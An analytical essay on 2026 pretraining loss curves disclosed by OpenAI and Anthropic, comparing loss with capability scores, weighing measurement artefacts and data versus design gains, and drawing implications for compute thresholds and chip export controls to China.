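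Pachocki's article gives the approximate figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The others come from a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model assigned to the correct token.

| Model | Year | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 0.99 | 37% |
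| GPT-4 | 2023 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 2024 | 0.904 | 40.5% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 41.6% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 40.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 46.7% |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 48.1% |

GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, still had a loss close to that of GPT-4, which was almost three years older. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 in February 2026. GPT-5.5 roughly matched GPT-4.5 in April, and GPT-5.6 Sol was at about 0.82.

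OpenAI published figures for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, fits two straight lines to these figures, leaving out the unreleased internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, the fall from GPT-4o's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's would have taken six and a half years. The first line smooths over an uneven pace, since most of the early improvement came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

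In the chart, GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, and o3's is almost identical. This is strong evidence that OpenAI built all three on essentially the same base model. It also fits Kourabi and Patel's account, in which OpenAI kept using that base for the GPT-5 series.

### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The losses below come from an article by 机器之心, which dates Fable 5.2 to September, but Anthropic introduced that model on 9 November.

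| Model | Date | Pre-training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 |
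| Three unreleased internal models | August, September and November 2026 | 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225 |

Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves are comparable, because each company uses its own data and units. Anthropic's numbers are much lower, but this doesn't mean its models predict text better.

Percentage changes remove the difference in units. From GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's loss fell by 16%. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Fable 5.2, over almost the same two and a half years, Anthropic's fell by 15%. Both losses fell by 19% if the comparison ends with each company's best internal model. The companies still measure loss on different texts, and one may contain more that no model could predict, so the close match may be partly luck.

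Anthropic's progress accelerated less than OpenAI's. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year between Claude 1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. From April to November 2026, counting the best internal model, it fell at a rate of about 0.043 a year, or 2.4 times as fast. OpenAI's sevenfold acceleration therefore isn't a good estimate for the whole industry. It is so large partly because OpenAI had improved its base models so little in the previous three years.

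### Latent ability or later training?

Pachocki describes AI development in two steps. Pre-training gives a model abilities that nobody can predict in detail, and prompting, fine-tuning and RL then draw out the ones people want. In his account, GPT-3.5's loss was low enough for fluent conversation. GPT-4's was low enough for useful step-by-step reasoning, which gave OpenAI a reason to develop reasoning models. OpenAI had been testing its models on open mathematics problems for more than a year when it upgraded to one with a loss of about 0.76, which began producing groundbreaking results. Pachocki expects more new abilities at a loss of around 0.68–0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

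The same chart can be read as showing that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar base models, but GPT-5.2, a reasoning model, could do far more. GPT-4.5 was the exception, since its main improvement was in pre-training. On this reading, pre-training became an important source of progress again only with GPT-5.3.

Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number.

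| Model | Pre-training loss (company's own measure) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The larger pre-training run behind GPT-4.5 added 10 points over GPT-4o. RL and longer reasoning added 15.5 points in o1 and 22 in o3, with almost no change in loss. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the more capable model. Faisal quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

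Anthropic's newest models differ in the same way, though by less. The internal model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 compared with 0.243) but also a lower score (175.8 compared with 177.4). Fable 5.2's loss was within 0.001 of the August model's, but it scored 179.4. 机器之心 points out that Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration, so comparisons within a company are more reliable than those between companies.

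Public scores also rose faster while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and RL became important.

Pachocki lists the fact that loss misses these gains among the weaknesses of his measure. But he could still say that o1 and o3 used abilities latent in GPT-4o's base model. That claim is hard to test with a loss curve, because any improvement without a change in loss could count as drawing out a latent ability. The experiments that compare a model's success rates before and after RL are more useful. They found that RL can make practically unsolvable problems easy if the base model sometimes produces the necessary steps.

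For dividing up chips, where additional compute brought improvements matters more than where an ability began. The evidence for 2023 to 2025 suggests that additional compute helped more in post-training than in pre-training, at least at OpenAI.

The 2026 gains are harder to divide between pre-training and post-training. The jump in mathematics followed a better base model, but OpenAI was also improving its post-training, and Pachocki doesn't report a test that changed only one. If pre-training had become the main driver, overall progress might have sped up along with the fall in loss. Epoch AI's public scores show little sign of that so far. The best OpenAI score rose by 5.1 points in the four months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Pro, and by 6.6 in the next four and a half months, to GPT-5.5 Pro. These periods are short and each score is uncertain by a few points, but a sevenfold acceleration would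 be hard to miss. METR also found no comparable acceleration in the index, according to 机器之心.

One possible explanation is that further gains from RL required more and more compute, as Toby Ord had predicted, and pre-training made up the shortfall. Another is that equal reductions in loss don't bring equal gains on the index. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and its loss was 0.028 lower. At that rate, the 0.141 reduction in loss from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have added 50 points. The actual increase was 27, even though Astra's post-training had probably improved as well.

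### Could the sudden fall be an artefact?

Ord also worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is a measurement artefact. There are several ways this could happen.

GPT-4o splits text into tokens with a newer tokenizer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used. Its larger vocabulary can fit more text into each token, which makes each token harder to predict. Suppose the newer tokenizer splits the test code into 5% fewer tokens. A model as good as GPT-4 would then have a loss of about 0.96 per token instead of 0.91, and GPT-4o's 0.904 would be a 6% improvement that doesn't show on the chart. OpenAI may have corrected for the change, but if it didn't, the flat part of the curve between GPT-4 and GPT-4o is misleading. Dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes would avoid the problem. The tokenizer is a less likely explanation for the fall in 2026, unless OpenAI changed it again.

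The choice of text could matter more. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) found that the relationship between a model's loss on one dataset and its loss on another, or on practical tasks, depends mainly on the pre-training data. Model size, the tokenizer and even large changes in network design had little effect. If OpenAI put much more code into its 2026 training data, its models' loss on company code could therefore fall faster than the models improved at other things. The later models might also have an unfair advantage if earlier models wrote some of the code in the snapshot, or if OpenAI trained the later ones on similar code from the same company.

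Small differences on the chart probably mean little. Kaplan notes that developers can raise a model's loss without harming its performance after RL, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pre-training. He worried that companies might do this to stay within a limit, but ordinary changes between training runs could have the same effect. OpenAI also used a fairly small amount of test code.

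Still, the 2026 fall in loss is unlikely to be entirely an artefact. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on the same code with the same tokenizer and reported a loss of 0.819, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's and far below GPT-4's, so a model can do well on the test without OpenAI's own training data. Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, on different text. These results support a real improvement in pre-training, but not the exact factor of seven.

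Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach on this code. If it is zero, OpenAI removed 16% of the avoidable loss between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra. If it is 0.5, because some of the code is impossible to predict, the figure is 35%. Pachocki therefore expects small reductions in loss to represent larger gains in ability as models approach the minimum.

### Better pre-training or more compute

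A lower loss can come from using more compute or from using it better. Raschka would like to see the chart plotted against training FLOP instead of dates, which would help separate the two, but OpenAI has not published those figures. Pachocki attributes the fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investments in compute, and less to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models.

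Anthropic has disclosed slightly more. Sam McCandlish, who also co-wrote the 2020 scaling laws paper and is now Anthropic's chief architect, said that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many used far less. These included models that advanced the frontier. Kaplan says algorithmic progress has been so fast that total training compute is now a much worse guide to capability than pre-training loss.

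The 2020 scaling law gives a rough idea of how much the methods improved. With unchanged methods and an exponent of 0.050, reducing the loss from 0.279 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 0.237 (Fable 5.2) would take about 26 times the compute. Epoch AI's lowest estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so Fable 5.2 would have needed at least 2.9 × 10²⁶. If Fable 5.2 was among the models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, better data and methods saved at least a factor of three. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also at the top of Epoch AI's range, they saved a factor of 26 or more. The exponent comes from much smaller models and different text, so these factors indicate only the scale of the savings.

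Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, used small models to measure the contributions of data and model design separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public dataset and a published recipe for building and training a model. The oldest pair was GPT-2's web text and design, and the newest included UltraFineWeb and OLMo 2. They then trained models with different combinations of data and recipe, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

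Patel and Han compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because loss on a fixed text would have favoured whichever dataset most resembled that text. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, improvements in data reduced the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, and improvements in model design reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent, as a simple model that added them explained 88% of the variation in scores.

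If the gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about 44 times less compute than one in 2019 for the same result, a factor of 1.9 a year. Lin and Heim estimated that the required compute halves every eight months, which is a factor of about 2.8 a year. The experiment's small scale may explain part of the difference, since V3's pre-training used about 330,000 times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest runs.

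Patel and Han give good reasons why the balance might be different for frontier models. Careful selection of training text helps a small model a lot because it can absorb only a limited amount, while a large model can learn from much more text of uneven quality. If the developer of a large model filters too strictly, the model has to train on the remaining text many times, which works less well than training once on a larger, messier collection. Besides saving compute, better designs such as mixtures of experts, more efficient attention and more stable training allow developers to train models that would otherwise fail or take too long. The experiment's 3.7-fold figure leaves out most of that benefit.

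The experiment also doesn't test synthetic data, which laboratories use widely. If synthetic text is a poor substitute for new human text, the largest source of improvement in the experiment could run out.

### Pre-training with fewer chips

Anthropic's disclosure lowers the estimate of how much computing power a state with a limited supply would need for a frontier training run. At 35% utilisation, 50,000 H100s take about 67 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. Those chips amount to less than 2% of the total computing power ChinaTalk estimated for China in April 2026. A large Chinese company could probably assemble that much, especially with licensed H200s, but it would also need to know how to get the same performance from a run of that size.

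A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would not have identified most of these models either. BIS has repealed its threshold, but California and New York still use the same number in their AI laws. Anthropic has called for lowering the legal threshold to 10²⁵, according to 机器之心. Under the counting rule, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training would fall just below 10²⁵ as well.

More chips remain an advantage even as methods improve. Under the 2020 law, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute has a loss about 12% higher if both use the same methods, or about 0.09 higher at GPT-6.2 Astra's level. OpenAI needed about four years to cut its loss by that much at its earlier pace, but seven months at its 2026 pace. When progress is faster, a given shortage of chips therefore delays a follower by less time, provided it has access to the same methods. The follower's models may still fall further behind in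 capability, because seven months now bring larger changes.

How quickly methods spread therefore matters a great deal. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are 6–7 months behind American ones, and would be 13–14 months behind if they couldn't follow the American laboratories closely. They learn from published techniques, American models' outputs, leaked or stolen secrets, and seeing which ideas have worked. The datasets and recipes that Patel and Han tested were all public, so chip controls could not have kept those gains from China. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, haven't published most of what they did in 2026.

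A Chinese laboratory could also look for better data on its own. Patel and Han's largest runs would take about 8 hours on one H100 at 35% utilisation, or 54 hours on an H20. Many such tests can run side by side on older chips that would be inconvenient for one large job. But the laboratory would still need larger experiments to learn which improvements carry over to a frontier model, and a chip shortage restricts those first. Pachocki thinks AI could produce a rapid series of pre-training discoveries as early as 2027. The laboratories with the strongest models and the most compute for testing would probably make them first.

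A follower might also decide that its base model is good enough and use its chips for RL. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that existing base models could lead to a superhuman AI researcher through post-training alone. They are discussing frontier models, though, and it is unclear whether the best Chinese base models are as good. In the chess experiments, a lower pre-training loss made later RL more productive, so a follower that stopped improving its base model could get less from each rollout.

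If pre-training continues to improve as quickly as it did in 2026, chips with fast arithmetic will be more valuable than they seemed during the H20 dispute. Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, so outsiders could check how far behind a Chinese base model is. If a release includes the base version, OpenAI could run it on the same company code and compare its pre-training directly with GPT-6.2 Astra's.
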